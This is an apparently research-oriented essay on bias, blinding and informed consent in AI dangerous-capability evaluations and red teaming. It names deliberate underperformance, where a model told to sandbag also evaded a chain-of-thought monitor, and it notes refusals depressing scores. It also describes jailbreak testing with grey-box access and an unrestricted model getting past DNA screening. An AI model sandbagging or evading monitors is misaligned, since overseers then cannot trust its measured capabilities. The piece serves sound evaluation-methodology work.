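| Blind to the arm, but add 1.0 to every plan because they distrust the developer | 5.0 | 5.8 | 0.8 | No |
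| Know the arm, and add 0.4 to plans written with AI | 4.0 | 5.2 | 1.2 | Yes |

The graders who know which arm they are grading reach the wrong verdict, even though their bias is less than half as large as that of the distrustful graders, who reach the right one.

A separate Amazon test has only one arm, so there is no second score to subtract. Experts rate work done with the model on a four-point scale, and the model reaches the threshold if at least 10% of the sampled conversations are rated "expert-level equivalent" or better. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 12 of 200 conversations deserve such a rating and another 16 fall just short. The true share is 6%. If distrust of the developer leads the panel to rate the 16 borderline cases that highly too, the share becomes 14% and the model exceeds the threshold. Admiration for a developer's models could have the same effect.

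Arm blinding may not be possible in this test. Amazon says in one place that the ratings are of plans and in another that they are of conversations. An expert who reads a conversation with a chatbot knows that AI was involved, although an alias could still hide whose AI it was.

Knowing the developer can also bias comparisons between companies. If one panel scores plans written with company X's model, another scores plans written with company Y's, and each knows which company it is grading, the difference in scores partly reflects the panels' opinions of X and Y. Comparing each model's uplift over an internet arm graded by the same panel is safer, because a bias that shifts all of a panel's scores equally cancels out when one arm's score is subtracted from the other's.

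Amazon requires a material difference to also be statistically significant at the 5% level, after a correction for testing many measures, and the same measure must pass in both the generative and the revisionist comparison. For an overall finding of uplift, the participants and scenarios must fit set definitions and the model must pass the expert-level test. More than 70% of the plans made with AI must also involve technical instruction from the model, checked with a keyword search, and the experts' average estimates of the chance that an attack would succeed must exceed thresholds drawn from real plots and thefts.

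Only the radiological plans showed material uplift, and they also met the other conditions. All four fields passed the expert-level test, with the share of expert-level ratings ranging from 19% in biology to 69% in chemistry. Biology's true share would be below 10% only if nearly half of its expert-level ratings were too generous, so a mild developer bias probably didn't change that result. Bias could have changed the result much more easily if the share had been 11%.

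Absolute estimates also depend heavily on who makes them. For the biological plans written or revised with AI, the technical experts put the average chance of mass casualties at 2.6%, while the experts on terrorism and security put it at 19.6%. These averages fell on opposite sides of the 4% threshold, and Amazon cautiously required even the lower one to exceed it. The difference needn't be bias, because the two groups know different things.

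### Absolute thresholds at Anthropic

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview reports a trial with a control arm that nevertheless measured the model against an absolute threshold. Biologists with PhD-level training had up to 16 hours to write a protocol for recovering a virus from synthetic DNA. Six had only the internet, ten had Claude Opus 4.6 and twelve had Mythos Preview without its usual safeguards. Mythos Preview also wrote five protocols on its own. Graders used a 96-point rubric with 18 "critical-failure gates" for errors that would each make the whole procedure fail.

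Protocols written with Mythos Preview had an average of 4.3 critical failures, compared with 6.6 for Opus 4.6, and were significantly better than those from the internet arm. However, Anthropic had decided to treat the result as notable if the average with Mythos Preview fell below 1.8. A bias that affected every arm equally would cancel out in a comparison between arms, but it would still shift the average being compared with 1.8.

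Anthropic doesn't state whether the graders knew which arm or model each protocol came from. The rubric limits bias somewhat, because checking whether a protocol leaves out an essential step takes less judgment than forming an overall impression. For the true result to be below 1.8, graders would also have had to count more than twice as many failures as there were. That seems unlikely, though hiding the arm from them would have been easy and would have removed the doubt.

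Other evidence in the same system card depends more on judgement. More than a dozen specialists questioned the model and rated its uplift on a scale from 0 to 4. The median was 2, the level that Anthropic treats as a meaningful sign that a model could help people make known weapons. A slightly stricter panel could have produced a median of 1. In another trial, ten biologists used Mythos Preview to plan a catastrophic scenario, and outside experts judged how much the model had helped. There was no control arm, so those experts necessarily knew that AI was involved. Anthropic did not rely on any one of these results, but it could not subtract out a bias that the experts shared.

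### When the biases do not cancel

Subtracting one arm's scores from the other's removes developer bias only if the bias is the same size in both arms. A grader who works out which plans had AI help may apply her opinion of the developer only to those. In the invented example, if distrust added 1.0 to the scores of the AI-assisted plans and nothing to the others, a true difference of 0.8 would become 1.8.

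The bias may also grow with the score. If graders inflate every mark by 25%, the invented averages of 4.0 and 4.8 become 5.0 and 6.0, and the difference rises from 0.8 to the one-point threshold. Bias could widen the gap in a similar way even with perfect arm blinding, because allegiance seems to matter most in doubtful cases. If AI help turns hopeless plans into middling ones, the AI arm will contain more of these cases.

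Scores near the top of the scale cause the opposite error. Suppose every internet plan deserves 8.5 out of 10 and every AI plan 9.7. A panel that wants to add a point to each can give only 9.5 and 10, so a real difference of 1.2 shrinks to 0.5.

*Scaffolding Human-AI Collaboration* (2026), a field experiment on how people work with AI, gives examples of these problems. An AI grader scored documents 4.9 points higher on average than human graders. Human checks were consistent with the excess being the same in every condition, in which case it would not affect comparisons between conditions. But on one task, the AI grader's scores also rose with word count, with a correlation of 0.65. If one condition leads people to write more, a grader's bias toward longer documents will look like an effect of that condition. On the other task, 68% of the scores were at the maximum, which leaves little room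 to detect differences between conditions.

Grading order can also bias the comparison. Panels may become stricter or more lenient over several weeks, so if they grade all the internet plans before the AI plans, the change in standards will look like uplift or hide it. Active Site's mixed batches prevent this, and organisers can do the same with written plans by shuffling them. Allocating graders at random helps prevent a similar bias. A grader who detests the developer does little harm if she grades a fair share of plans from both arms, but she will distort the comparison if most of her plans come from one arm.

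Finally, a developer's name can change what participants do. People who trust a famous model may follow its advice more closely and write better or worse plans as a result. Showing participants an alias like FarSite prevents this. Hiding the name only from graders doesn't, because the difference in quality is real and they will score it correctly.

### Guessing the arm from the style

Deleting phrases such as "the LLM told me" removes only the most obvious clue that a participant used AI. In the Scale AI and SecureBio study, answers written with AI access were about 38 words longer on average and 22 percentage points more likely to set out their reasoning in step-by-step lists. They also used slightly more connecting words such as "therefore" and were slightly less clear. A grader who has read a lot of chatbot prose could notice these patterns without trying. One who uses a particular company's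 model every day might even recognise it.

Amazon's set form probably hid some of these differences, but experts' guesses about who wrote a plan could still affect their grades. Amazon told them not to penalise a plan for using brief bullet points if they were fairly certain that its author could have supplied more detail. A grader who suspects that a capable AI wrote the bullet points may be more certain of this than one who thinks a student did.

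Organisers can test whether the blinding held by asking graders to guess. After scoring each plan, but before seeing any results, the grader answers "AI", "no AI" or "don't know". A blinding index turns the guesses into a number. One common version from clinical trials, Bang's index, is calculated separately for each arm:

blinding index = (correct guesses − wrong guesses) ÷ all answers, including "don't know"

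Random guessing would give an index of 0, while 1 means every guess was right and −1 means every guess was wrong. Suppose graders guess the source of 100 plans from each arm. For the AI plans, they are right 60 times, wrong 20 times and unsure 20 times, which gives an index of 0.4. For the internet plans, they are right 45 times, wrong 35 times and unsure 20 times, which gives 0.1. These results would suggest that the graders recognised a fair number of the AI plans.

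The two values need to be read together, because a grader who answers "AI" every time scores 1 for the AI arm and −1 for the internet arm even though she can't tell the two arms apart.

A high index doesn't prove that style gave the arm away, either. If AI improves the plans, a grader who expects this can guess "AI" for the good ones and will often be right. Organisers should therefore ask what prompted each guess, because "it reads like a chatbot" points to a leak and "it was the best plan I read" may not. They could also give the plans to people who know chatbots well but not the science, and see whether these readers can identify the AI plans from the writing alone. To check developer blinding, they could ask graders to name the company and compare their success with chance, which is 25% for four equally likely candidates.

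Gupta and colleagues don't report a test of this kind, so it is hard to know how blind Amazon's graders were. Collecting the graders' guesses would have taken a few seconds per plan.

If graders can recognise the AI plans, the organisers could have someone rewrite all the plans in one plain style before grading. But a muddled plan is harder to follow, and a skilled rewriter may fix it without anyone noticing. Rewriting would also make the internet plans look better than their authors could have managed alone. A safer option is to rewrite only a sample, have different graders score the original and rewritten versions, and check whether the gap between the arms changes.

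## Why red teamers and elicitors often need to know the model

Withholding information about the model from a red teamer can make the test worse, because she is searching for weaknesses and may miss one she would have found had she known more. This differs from grading an attack plan, where knowing the plan's source can bias the grader's assessment of its quality.

Suppose, for illustration, that each prompt a red teamer tries has a 1% chance of getting past the safeguards. In 100 independent tries, she has a 63% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰). If not knowing how the safeguards work halves each prompt's chance to 0.5%, her chance of at least one success falls to 39%. Real attempts aren't independent, because people learn from failure, but someone who can see why an attempt failed probably learns faster.

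The same calculation shows a risk in telling her who made the model. If she likes the company and gives up after 20 tries, her chance of success is only 18% even with the better prompts, so loyalty can reduce her chance more than not knowing the model would. An organiser could in principle avoid both problems by describing the safeguards, the version and the tools without naming the company, but the name also lets her look up attacks that worked on the company's earlier models and read its rules on what the model should refuse.

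### OpenAI's practice in 2024

Ahmad and colleagues describe four levels of access that OpenAI might give red teamers. Some safeguards are refusals the model has learnt, and others, such as filters, are part of the system around it.

| Access | What testers can learn | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Early model without safeguards | First signs of what the model can do | It is harder to use and may not show its full abilities |
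| Unreleased model with some safeguards | Whether its refusals hold, and what later training has added | It is not as safe as the planned product |
| Unreleased model with safeguards in the model and the system | Whether the surrounding protections hold too | It may lack the product's monitoring and enforcement |
| Released product | How everything works together for ordinary users | Users already have it |

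A red teamer can't interpret her results if she doesn't know whether she is testing an early model without safeguards or a released product. A dangerous answer from the early model is no surprise, but the same answer from the released product needs urgent attention. She could also spend days on a flaw the company has already fixed.

According to Ahmad and colleagues, the instructions might describe the model's known capabilities and limits, its existing safeguards, the interface, the risks to test first and the way to record results. But the phrase "to the extent appropriate" sets no minimum for what testers are told about the model, so they could receive several pages on its weak points or a single line. OpenAI may have good reasons to keep this discretion, since details of a working attack are an information hazard, but an outsider can't tell from the phrase how well informed the testers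 were.

Telling people less at the start of an open-ended search can also help, because a list of known weaknesses may send them all to the same places. Red teamers discovered that GPT-4o, a model that can hold spoken conversations, sometimes imitated the user's voice. Instructions that covered only familiar risks probably wouldn't have led anyone to look for that. An organiser could let testers explore freely for a day or two, then tell them what it knows.

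OpenAI could hardly have hidden its name from its red teamers. Some worked through its API and others through a product it planned to release. OpenAI also used a feedback platform that showed several replies side by side, and only that platform could plausibly have concealed which model wrote them. Early access is also valuable to red teamers. Ahmad and colleagues worry that it gives those with research or business interests an unfair head start, and it may also give them a reason to stay on good terms with the company.

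### What attackers could see in 2026

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes much deeper access. Four private red-teaming organisations looked for jailbreaks, which are prompts or techniques that get past a model's safeguards. They had "grey-box" access, meaning they could see part of the system's inner workings. When an attempt failed, they learnt which stage of the safeguards had blocked it, whereas an ordinary user might see only a refusal. The organisations had longstanding relationships with OpenAI, and testers had become familiar with its policies and how it judged attacks by working on several launches.

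OpenAI's own red teamers could see even more, including the safeguard policies and the model's chain of thought (the reasoning it writes before answering). They also had a lot of computing power. Running the model under attack in one part of their automated search took the equivalent of 200,000 hours on a single A100 graphics processor.

The four organisations found no jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria, which is more reassuring than the same result from people who could see only refusals. OpenAI's internal searches did find new jailbreaks that made the model help develop software exploits, and the company then added protections against them. This fits the idea that attackers who know more find more, but it isn't a fair test, because the two groups also differed in computing power and OpenAI may not have held their findings to the same standard.

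A long relationship can also create allegiance, though it's hard to say which way that would bias the findings. A firm that wants to be hired for the next launch might avoid embarrassing its client, or it might look harder for a dramatic flaw to prove its worth.

### Why elicitors need to know the version

SecureBio tested several versions of an earlier OpenAI model before release. One task in its *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* was to design genetic sequences that would get past the screening tools used by companies that sell DNA. The version that OpenAI planned to launch refused outright. A "railfree" version, without filters or learnt refusals, usually got past one commercial screening algorithm with a known method, though a criminal would find the method inconvenient to carry out. An elicitor who had only the launch version, and didn't know that the railfree one existed, would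 have learnt nothing about whether the model could do the task.

Refusals can also go unnoticed in an average score. GPT-6 Astra scored 63% on a set of 60 questions about practical laboratory knowledge, below the expert baseline of 80%. OpenAI then counted every refusal as a correct answer, which raised the score to 90%. The model's real ability presumably lies between the two figures, and only someone who knows about its safety training would think to check how much refusals had lowered the score.

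Deliberate underperformance, or sandbagging, would be harder to spot. When OpenAI told Astra to do badly on a test of dangerous knowledge, its accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. When OpenAI also told it to avoid detection, a monitor that read its chain of thought caught less than 11% of the sandbagged answers. Astra was following instructions, so this doesn't show that it would sandbag without being told to. Still, a chemist who knows how the model has performed on similar work has a better chance of noticing a suspiciously poor answer than one who knows it only by an alias.

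The developer usually knows most about how to get good work out of its model, but it shouldn't control the test. For GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI suggested ways to get the model's best performance, while SecureBio kept control of its own methods. This division seems sensible because SecureBio could use OpenAI's knowledge without letting the company steer it away from awkward questions.

The domain expert doesn't need to have all this knowledge herself. In its system card for Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic reports that getting the best scientific work from a model still takes scientific expertise, expertise in language models and, often, repeated attempts. In one exercise, it paired each of six biologists with a specialist in using language models and asked each pair to plan how to protect crops against an imaginary engineered fungus. Two of the three pairs with a general microbiologist beat all three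 pairs with a plant disease specialist. The sample is tiny, but the result suggests that a biologist can do without detailed knowledge of the model if her partner has it.

When the aim is to measure what a model can do alone, the expert's knowledge can distort the result. OpenAI had its security experts supervise Astra as it attacked a web browser and the core of an operating system. They could watch for danger and check the findings, but OpenAI forbade them to offer the model any ideas. OpenAI could protect the measurement by restricting what the experts told Astra, so it didn't need to hide the model from them.

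### When the attacker also gives the score

The argument from search applies to finding a failure, not to deciding how serious it is. Ahmad and colleagues describe how OpenAI's red teamers also rate the risk of what they find, sometimes adding notes on how they chose the rating. A red teamer's opinion of the company can bias this estimate, as it can any other grade.

Anthropic relies heavily on such estimates for chemical and biological weapons. It asked the specialists to work with Claude Mythos Preview on a scenario much deadlier than COVID-19 or, for chemical weapons, one that would kill more than 3,000 people. They then rated the model's uplift from 0 to 4 and the scenario's feasibility from 0 to 3, and ratings like these can't be blind. Anthropic describes the feasibility ratings for Mythos 5 as "self-graded", and it used the same two scales for Mythos 5.1.

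The companies disclose the following about their red teamers.

| Model | Red teamers | Task | Known familiarity with the developer's models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | More than a dozen biology and biosecurity experts, and two experts in chemical weapons defence | Build scenarios and rate them | Some had tested Claude Opus 4.6 |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Internal experts and a panel from the consultancy Deloitte, numbers not given | Build scenarios and rate them | Some had tested earlier models |
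| Claude Mythos 5.1 | Three chemists, biology experts (number not given) and Anthropic's science fellows | Build scenarios; the experts also rated theirs | Some biologists had tested Mythos 5 |
| GPT-6 Astra | Four private organisations, number of people not given | Find jailbreaks that leave the model capable | Testers knew OpenAI's safeguards from earlier launches |

Neither company explains in its account of this red teaming how it recruited the individual experts. Anthropic also doesn't state what it told them about the model. Some of the experts compared it with an earlier model, so they could evidently tell the two apart, but they may have known them only as "model A" and "model B". It would be wrong to assume either that Anthropic told them nothing about the model or that it briefed them fully.

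Experts who know they are testing a newer model may expect it to be better. Two experts who had tested Opus 4.6 gave the same scenario a higher feasibility score with Mythos Preview, which Anthropic presents as a sign of improvement. It may well be one, since the newer model was much more capable in general, but the experts' expectations could also have contributed. However, Anthropic reports that the returning biologists rated Mythos 5.1 equal to Mythos 5 or lower, so they were willing to say that a new model was no better, whatever they had expected.

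On a small panel, one expert's rating can also change the result. Two of the three chemists who tested Mythos 5.1 rated its help as comparable to a knowledgeable expert's, a 3 on the scale, and the third gave it 0. The median was therefore 3, but it would have been 0 if one of the first two had agreed with the third. Anthropic's rule for Mythos Preview had a similar weakness. Under that rule, the ratings would have counted as a sign of the more serious danger, help with new kinds of weapon, only if at least a third of the experts, and no fewer than three, gave the top score of 4. The two chemists could never have met that condition by themselves, even if both had given a 4.

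Outside reviewers of the Mythos 5.1 assessment agreed with Anthropic that the model probably falls short of the more serious threshold. They objected that the conclusion depends too much on the subjective judgement of a few people, possibly fewer than ten, and called for larger panels. They were also concerned that Anthropic hadn't asked a third party to check this part of its work.

Larger panels would make the scores less erratic, but they wouldn't remove a bias that the experts share. Thirty biologists who all expect each new model to be more dangerous could give a stable but wrong answer. Blinding can remove a shared bias, but it wouldn't make the scores from a panel of only three chemists less erratic.

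A better remedy for both problems is to have one group attack the model and another judge the results. Anthropic partly did this for Mythos 5, in a trial where seven chemists used the model, three had only the internet, and external experts graded their work independently. For cyberattacks, OpenAI can rely less on opinion. It first checks how much forbidden behaviour a jailbreak unlocks, then uses ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks, to see whether the jailbroken model is still competent. Biology has no equivalent that a company could safely run before a launch. Anthropic can't build the weapons in its experts' scenarios to find out whether they would work, so it will still need human judgement for these risks.

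### Evaluators inside the company

In October 2026, Anthropic announced that it had given six people from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, access similar to an employee's. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. In November, OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. These organisations work within an agreed scope and publish independently, although OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

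These embedded evaluators can't be blind to the developer, so their independence depends on what they can see and publish. This works better than blinding for finding failures, because an evaluator who can read internal records may discover a problem that no outsider would think to look for, and a company that can't veto the report will find it hard to hide that problem.

Publication rights also give readers some assurance that unfavourable findings will come out, which a contractor's blinded panel may not. Robertson's disclosure rule was meant to provide that assurance in court. The assurance depends partly on what is redacted. A report can omit the details of a dangerous method without changing its conclusion, but readers could be unable to judge a criticism if the evidence for it is removed.

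Evaluators who are free to publish can still favour the developer. Murrie's forensic experts could give any score they liked, but on average their scores favoured the side they believed had hired them. An embedded evaluator may spend months among the developer's staff and hope to be invited back. SecureBio, which worked at more of a distance, ended its account of GPT-5.6 Sol by thanking OpenAI's team and looking forward to more work with AI developers. That is ordinary courtesy and not evidence of bias, but outside evaluators do depend on developers for access. METR is in a slightly stronger position because it works with two competing companies, and losing one wouldn't end its access to the most capable models.

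Whether access and publication rights can replace blinding therefore depends on what the evaluator reports. METR's opinion of Anthropic hardly matters if it publishes an attack that others can repeat. But if METR rates a risk "low" based on evidence readers can't see, they have to trust its judgement, and neither employee-like access nor a right to publish shows that this judgement is unbiased. Graders who don't know who the developer is would still be useful for such ratings, and embedded evaluators would be well placed to choose the evidence those graders read.

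## What informed consent requires experts to be told

Informed consent is agreement given by someone who has been told what they need to know to decide. Research ethics has detailed rules about it, but they protect research subjects, and many experts who work on AI evaluations probably don't count as subjects. What an organiser must tell a virologist therefore depends on her role in the study and who is running it, as well as what she would like to know.

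### Which experts are research subjects

The main American rules are the Common Rule, a set of regulations shared by many federal agencies. *Definitions for purposes of this policy* (2020), in the Code of Federal Regulations, defines a human subject as a living individual "about whom" a researcher obtains information by intervening or interacting with them, and then uses or analyses it. A person is also a subject if a researcher obtains or uses their identifiable private information, such as a medical record.

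A novice in an uplift study clearly meets this definition. The organisers assign her to an arm, measure how well she does and use the result to estimate how much AI helps people like her. Active Site's laboratory trial, for example, had approval from an ethics board. A grader is different because the marks she gives are about the plans rather than about her.

*Resolving the Human Subjects Status of Machine Learning's Crowdworkers* (Kaushik, Lipton and London, 2022) bases its analysis on this distinction between information "about" a worker and information merely "from" one. It concerns crowdworkers, whom researchers hire online for small tasks such as labelling text. They argue that nobody thinks a researcher who labels the text herself is experimenting on herself, so a person she hires to do the same labelling isn't a subject either. Otherwise, every member of every research team would be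 a subject. This seems right for most grading. A company's own chemist could grade the attack plans, and hiring an outside chemist doesn't turn the grading into an experiment on him.

The table applies their distinction to the five expert roles. An ethics board could disagree with any of the entries.

| Role | What organisers collect | Probably a subject? | What could change the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
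| Participant | Performance with or without AI | Yes | Very little |
| Comparison expert | Score on the test the model takes | Yes | Very little |
| Grader | Marks for plans or answers | No | Studying how graders differ |
| Attacker | Prompts, replies and risk ratings | No | Studying how experts attack |
| Question author | Questions and answers | No | Studying who writes the hardest questions |

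Boards disagree about what counts as research on human subjects. Kaushik and colleagues quote Whittier College's board, which advises that interviews about things, products or policies may not count. Loyola University's board counts any project that interacts with participants and will publish its data. Two organisers with identical panels of graders could therefore get opposite answers about whether their projects count.

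An expert who starts as a grader can also become a research subject during a project. Amazon compared its technical experts' estimates of mass casualties with those of its security experts, which is arguably a study of the graders. Asking graders to guess which plans had AI help would also produce information about the graders, and an experiment in which different graders were told different things about the client would certainly make them subjects.

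The same can happen to attackers. In one study that Kaushik and colleagues discuss, crowdworkers tried to provoke a chatbot into unsafe replies. The workers may not have been subjects, but the researchers also classified their offensive language, so someone could later work out which workers were best at using it. A log of a chemist's attempts to get instructions for a nerve agent could similarly reveal how much she knows about making one.

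Kaushik and colleagues also found a loophole in ethics review. One team can collect data from workers and release it without their names, and another can then use the data to study the workers. A single project that did both would need review, but the two separate projects may not. Kaushik and colleagues propose treating the release of such data the same way as its analysis when deciding whether a project needs review. They also cite a count in which only 14 of 703 crowdsourcing papers at the leading language-processing conferences from 2015 to 2020 described ethics approval or an exemption.

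### When the rules bind a company

The Common Rule covers research that a participating federal agency conducts, supports or regulates (Code of Federal Regulations, 2017). A company that tests its model with its own money is usually outside the rule, even if it recruits hundreds of people who are clearly research subjects. It can come under the rule by taking federal money for the study, or in effect by working with a university that applies the same standards to all its research. State law can also require research on people to meet the federal standards whoever pays for it, as Maryland's does.

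To count as research, an investigation must also be systematic and designed to contribute to generalisable knowledge. A test meant only to decide whether one model is ready for release might not qualify, but a published trial of how much AI helps novices almost certainly would. System cards are harder to classify because they report on one product but other researchers learn from them.

The rule also excludes operational activities that an agency authorises to support intelligence, defence or other national security missions, and the agency decides which activities qualify. A government body testing a model for weapons risks might be able to use this exclusion, so working for a government does not guarantee an expert more protection than working for a company.

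Organisers of many AI evaluations can therefore choose whether to follow the Common Rule. Its details are still worth knowing because it was written for people who, like these experts, have to decide whether to join a study without knowing everything about it.

### What subjects must be told

The Code of Federal Regulations (2019) requires researchers to explain the purposes of the study, how long it will take and what the subject will do. They must describe foreseeable risks and any benefits to the subject or to others, and make clear that the subject can refuse or leave without penalty. If they collect identifiable private information, they must also say whether it might be used in future studies without further consent once identifiers are removed.

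The list doesn't include the name of the funder. Its only item on commercial profit requires telling subjects, when appropriate, that a company may profit from their biospecimens, such as blood or tissue. It doesn't cover profit from what a subject knows, such as an expert's knowledge of virology.

Researchers might still have to disclose the funder under a broader requirement. They must give people the information that "a reasonable person would want to have" to decide whether to take part, and a chance to discuss it. They must also start with the key reasons someone might or might not want to take part. This wording covers more than risks. A statement that the study "evaluates written procedures" would probably fall short if the procedures were plans for chemical attacks and the experts' marks would help a company decide whether to release a model.

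An ethics board can waive consent, or let researchers leave parts of it out, if all of these conditions hold:

- The study involves no more than minimal risk, meaning no more harm or discomfort than people ordinarily meet in daily life or in routine examinations.
- The researchers could not practicably do the study without the waiver or change.
- If the study uses identifiable private information, the researchers could not practicably do it with that information in another form.
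- The waiver or change will not adversely affect the subjects' rights and welfare.
- Whenever appropriate, the subjects will get additional pertinent information afterwards.

A board that only alters the consent process may drop items from the list, such as the study's purpose, but not the reasonable-person requirement. Only a full waiver removes that requirement. Read strictly, this means a board can't simply delete the company's name from a consent form if a reasonable person would want to know it. The practicability condition should also rule out secrecy for convenience. Blinded grading requires withholding the study arm from graders, but a study can usually go ahead when they know its purpose. It's less clear what a board should do if a company would cancel the study rather than be named.

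When the board weighs a study's risks, its instructions say it should not consider the possible long-range effects of applying the knowledge gained, such as effects on public policy. That rule fits AI evaluations badly, because a virologist may worry much more about how a company will use her work than about any risk to her from taking part. The board's approval doesn't mean that anyone has considered that worry.

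### The exemption for agreed deception

Some low-risk studies are exempt from most of the Common Rule. One exemption covers "benign behavioral interventions", which must be brief, harmless, painless and unlikely to offend or embarrass adult subjects. A study that deceives subjects about its nature or purposes qualifies only if they have agreed in advance to be unaware or misled.

A US federal advisory committee, in recommendations published by the health department (HHS, 2017), suggests that "brief" should mean a few minutes to a few hours on a single day. One example it thinks qualifies is a study of tipping. Customers booking a restaurant table agree to fill in a survey after the meal, and some get a bill with a suggested service charge. They don't know what the survey is about, but they have been told that they will learn certain aspects of the study only at the end.

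It rejects another example in which students use a simulated dating app and a member of the research team, posing as a possible date, turns them down. These students also know that the researchers are withholding something, but being turned down could humiliate them. Agreeing to be deceived therefore doesn't make a harmful deception acceptable.

An uplift study that took one afternoon and withheld the model's name might be exempt from ethics review, if the task wasn't distressing. Active Site's eight-week trial and Amazon's two-day sessions were both far too long to qualify. A longer study can still go ahead, but it needs ethics review.

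### Funding and deception in other codes

The Declaration of Helsinki, the World Medical Association's statement of principles for medical research, is more explicit about money. Its 2024 revision says researchers must tell potential participants about sources of funding and any potential conflicts of interest, as well as the study's aims, methods and risks. If the declaration governed an uplift study, the organisers would have to disclose that an AI developer was paying for it. But the declaration covers medical research and isn't itself a law. An AI company can reasonably say that it doesn't apply to testing whether a chatbot helps someone grow a virus, which is biological research but not medical research in the relevant sense. The company would find it harder to justify telling experts less about funding than patients are told.

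*Deception in Research on the Placebo Effect* (Miller, Wendler and Swartzman, 2005) sets out the conditions under which the American Psychological Association (APA) allows deception. The study must have significant value, and there must be no feasible, effective alternative without deception. Psychologists may not deceive people about research likely to cause physical pain or severe emotional distress. They must explain the deception as early as feasible, and no later than the end of data collection, and let people withdraw their data. The APA has been revising its code, and its *Ethics Committee Presents* announced that a session at the August 2026 convention would cover the current draft.

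This sets a clearer deadline than the Common Rule, which requires later disclosure only "whenever appropriate". A psychologist who conceals a client as part of a deception must disclose this by the end of data collection, even if the client wants to stay anonymous until a product launch.

*What do international ethics guidelines say* includes a checklist for ethics committees that treats incomplete disclosure more leniently than deception. Incomplete disclosure must be truly necessary, hide no risk that is more than minimal and come with a plan for debriefing. For deception, the committee should also check that researchers have withheld nothing that would cause a reasonable person to refuse. This difference is hard to defend, because an expert who would have refused loses the chance to do so in both cases.

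### Can people consent to not knowing?

Wendler and Miller think people can consent to being deceived if they know the study involves deception. They call this authorised deception. The model consent form in their paper with Swartzman states that the researchers have intentionally misdescribed parts of the study, that an independent ethics committee has found the description of the major risks and benefits accurate, and that an explanation will follow. The same approach can cover withheld information, and is then authorised concealment.

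The APA's conditions don't protect people who would refuse to join any study that used deception. Even if the deception is harmless and promptly explained afterwards, these people can refuse only if the researchers warn them beforehand. Miller and colleagues compare debriefing to compensation for negligence, which makes up for some of the damage but doesn't cancel the violation of a person's rights.

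The evidence is thin but mildly reassuring for researchers who worry that a warning might make people suspicious and spoil the results. In one experiment, 68 psychology students read transcripts from a rape trial, and half had been told that they might be purposefully misinformed. The warning made no difference to how they assigned responsibility, though Miller and colleagues caution that psychology students may expect deception anyway. They also mention a clinical study in which telling people that some details were being withheld had no substantial effect on enrolment. They argue that if a warning did put many people off, this would suggest that those people didn't want to be deceived and would cast doubt on deceiving them without a warning.

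Um (2024), in *Honesty in Human Subject Research*, accepts that asking for agreement is one of the most promising solutions but finds this consent form too vague. A person who agrees that "certain aspects" may be false doesn't know what she is agreeing to. Um suggests that researchers could instead list the possibilities, for example by telling people that a pill is either a drug or sugar. Or they could name the subject they may deceive people about and promise to be honest about everything else. Poker players accept bluffing about cards in this way, but not hiding an ace in a sleeve.

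Both suggestions suit AI evaluations well. An invitation could list four developers and explain that one of them made the model. An expert who objects to any of the four can decline, and those who accept don't learn which company it is. The organisers would lose some experts who object only to a company that isn't involved. They could also promise that they are withholding only the developer's name, and that everything they say about pay, purpose and reuse is complete and true.

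Hiding a name is easier to justify than telling a lie. As Miller and colleagues point out, patients in an ordinary placebo trial know that they may get either the drug or the placebo, so the researchers withhold a fact without stating anything false. Developer blinding can work the same way. An expert's consent to it seems valid if she knows what kind of fact is being withheld, roughly what the possible answers are and when she will find out. An expert who agrees to work for "a client", with no promise that it will ever be named, knows none of these things.

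People who might take part in such studies don't all agree about what is acceptable. In the interviews reported in *Considering the case for an antidepressant drug trial involving temporary deception*, only one potential participant, a psychiatrist, thought deception in research was intrinsically unethical, but the interviewees reached no consensus on any of the strategies the researchers described.

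### Is the company's name material?

A fact is material if it could reasonably affect someone's decision, but the rules set different thresholds. Under the Common Rule, it is enough that a reasonable person would want the information, whereas the international checklist's test for deception is whether the information would make that person refuse. Many experts might want to know the developer's name but accept the job anyway, so the name would be material for them under the first test but not the second.

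Those who think the developer's name is immaterial can point out that it doesn't affect the expert's own risk. A chemist reads the same unpleasant plans whichever company built the model. Researchers also can't disclose everything that might matter to somebody. Um gives the example of a participant who hates pink and would have refused to take part had she known that the laboratory walls were pink.

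But Um uses the example to distinguish an oversight from a decision. A researcher who doesn't think to mention the walls has not been dishonest, but one who deceives people about something, assuming that no reasonable person would mind, has made the choice for them. That most people wouldn't mind doesn't justify the deception to someone who does. An organiser who gives a model an alias makes the same kind of decision, although hiding a name is milder than deceiving someone about it.

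Two studies suggest that professionals also care whom and what their work serves. Researchers were more willing to review a paper when Huber and colleagues' invitation named a Nobel laureate, and some forensic psychologists in Neal's survey refused death penalty cases, presumably for reasons other than physical danger. Neither study was about AI companies, but experts may well feel the same about them. An expert may also worry about moral complicity, meaning that she shares responsibility for what a company does with her help.

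Experts need to know which company is promising to use their marks only for safety testing, because that promise is more credible from some companies than from others. A better argument for leaving out the name is therefore only partly right. It holds that experts mostly care about how a company will use their work, so full disclosure of the purpose would give them nearly everything they need.

On balance, the developer's identity is material to enough experts that organisers shouldn't hide it permanently. Hiding it until the grading ends, with the experts' agreement, is much easier to defend. For clinical trials, *Reducing bias in trials due to reactions to measurement* sensibly advises justifying any withholding in the protocol and the ethics application, and withholding as little as possible for as short a time as possible.

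### Data protection and unnamed clients

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) can help experts whom research ethics rules leave out, because it applies to personal data whether or not the person is a research subject. Personal data is information that relates to an identifiable person, which includes an expert's name, CV and bank details, and probably her marks and comments. In *EDPS v SRB* (2025), the EU's Court of Justice held that a person's opinions relate to that person. A grader's comment on a plan can therefore be her personal data, even though under the Common Rule it is only about the plan.

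The GDPR places most duties on the "controller", the organisation that decides why and how to use the data. When a controller collects data directly from someone, it must tell them its identity and contact details, its purposes and the recipients or categories of recipient. The GDPR has no exception for withholding this information to avoid bias. If an AI developer and a contractor decide together why and how to use the experts' data, both are controllers and must be named. If the contractor alone decides, it can name only itself and describe the recipients as "AI developers".

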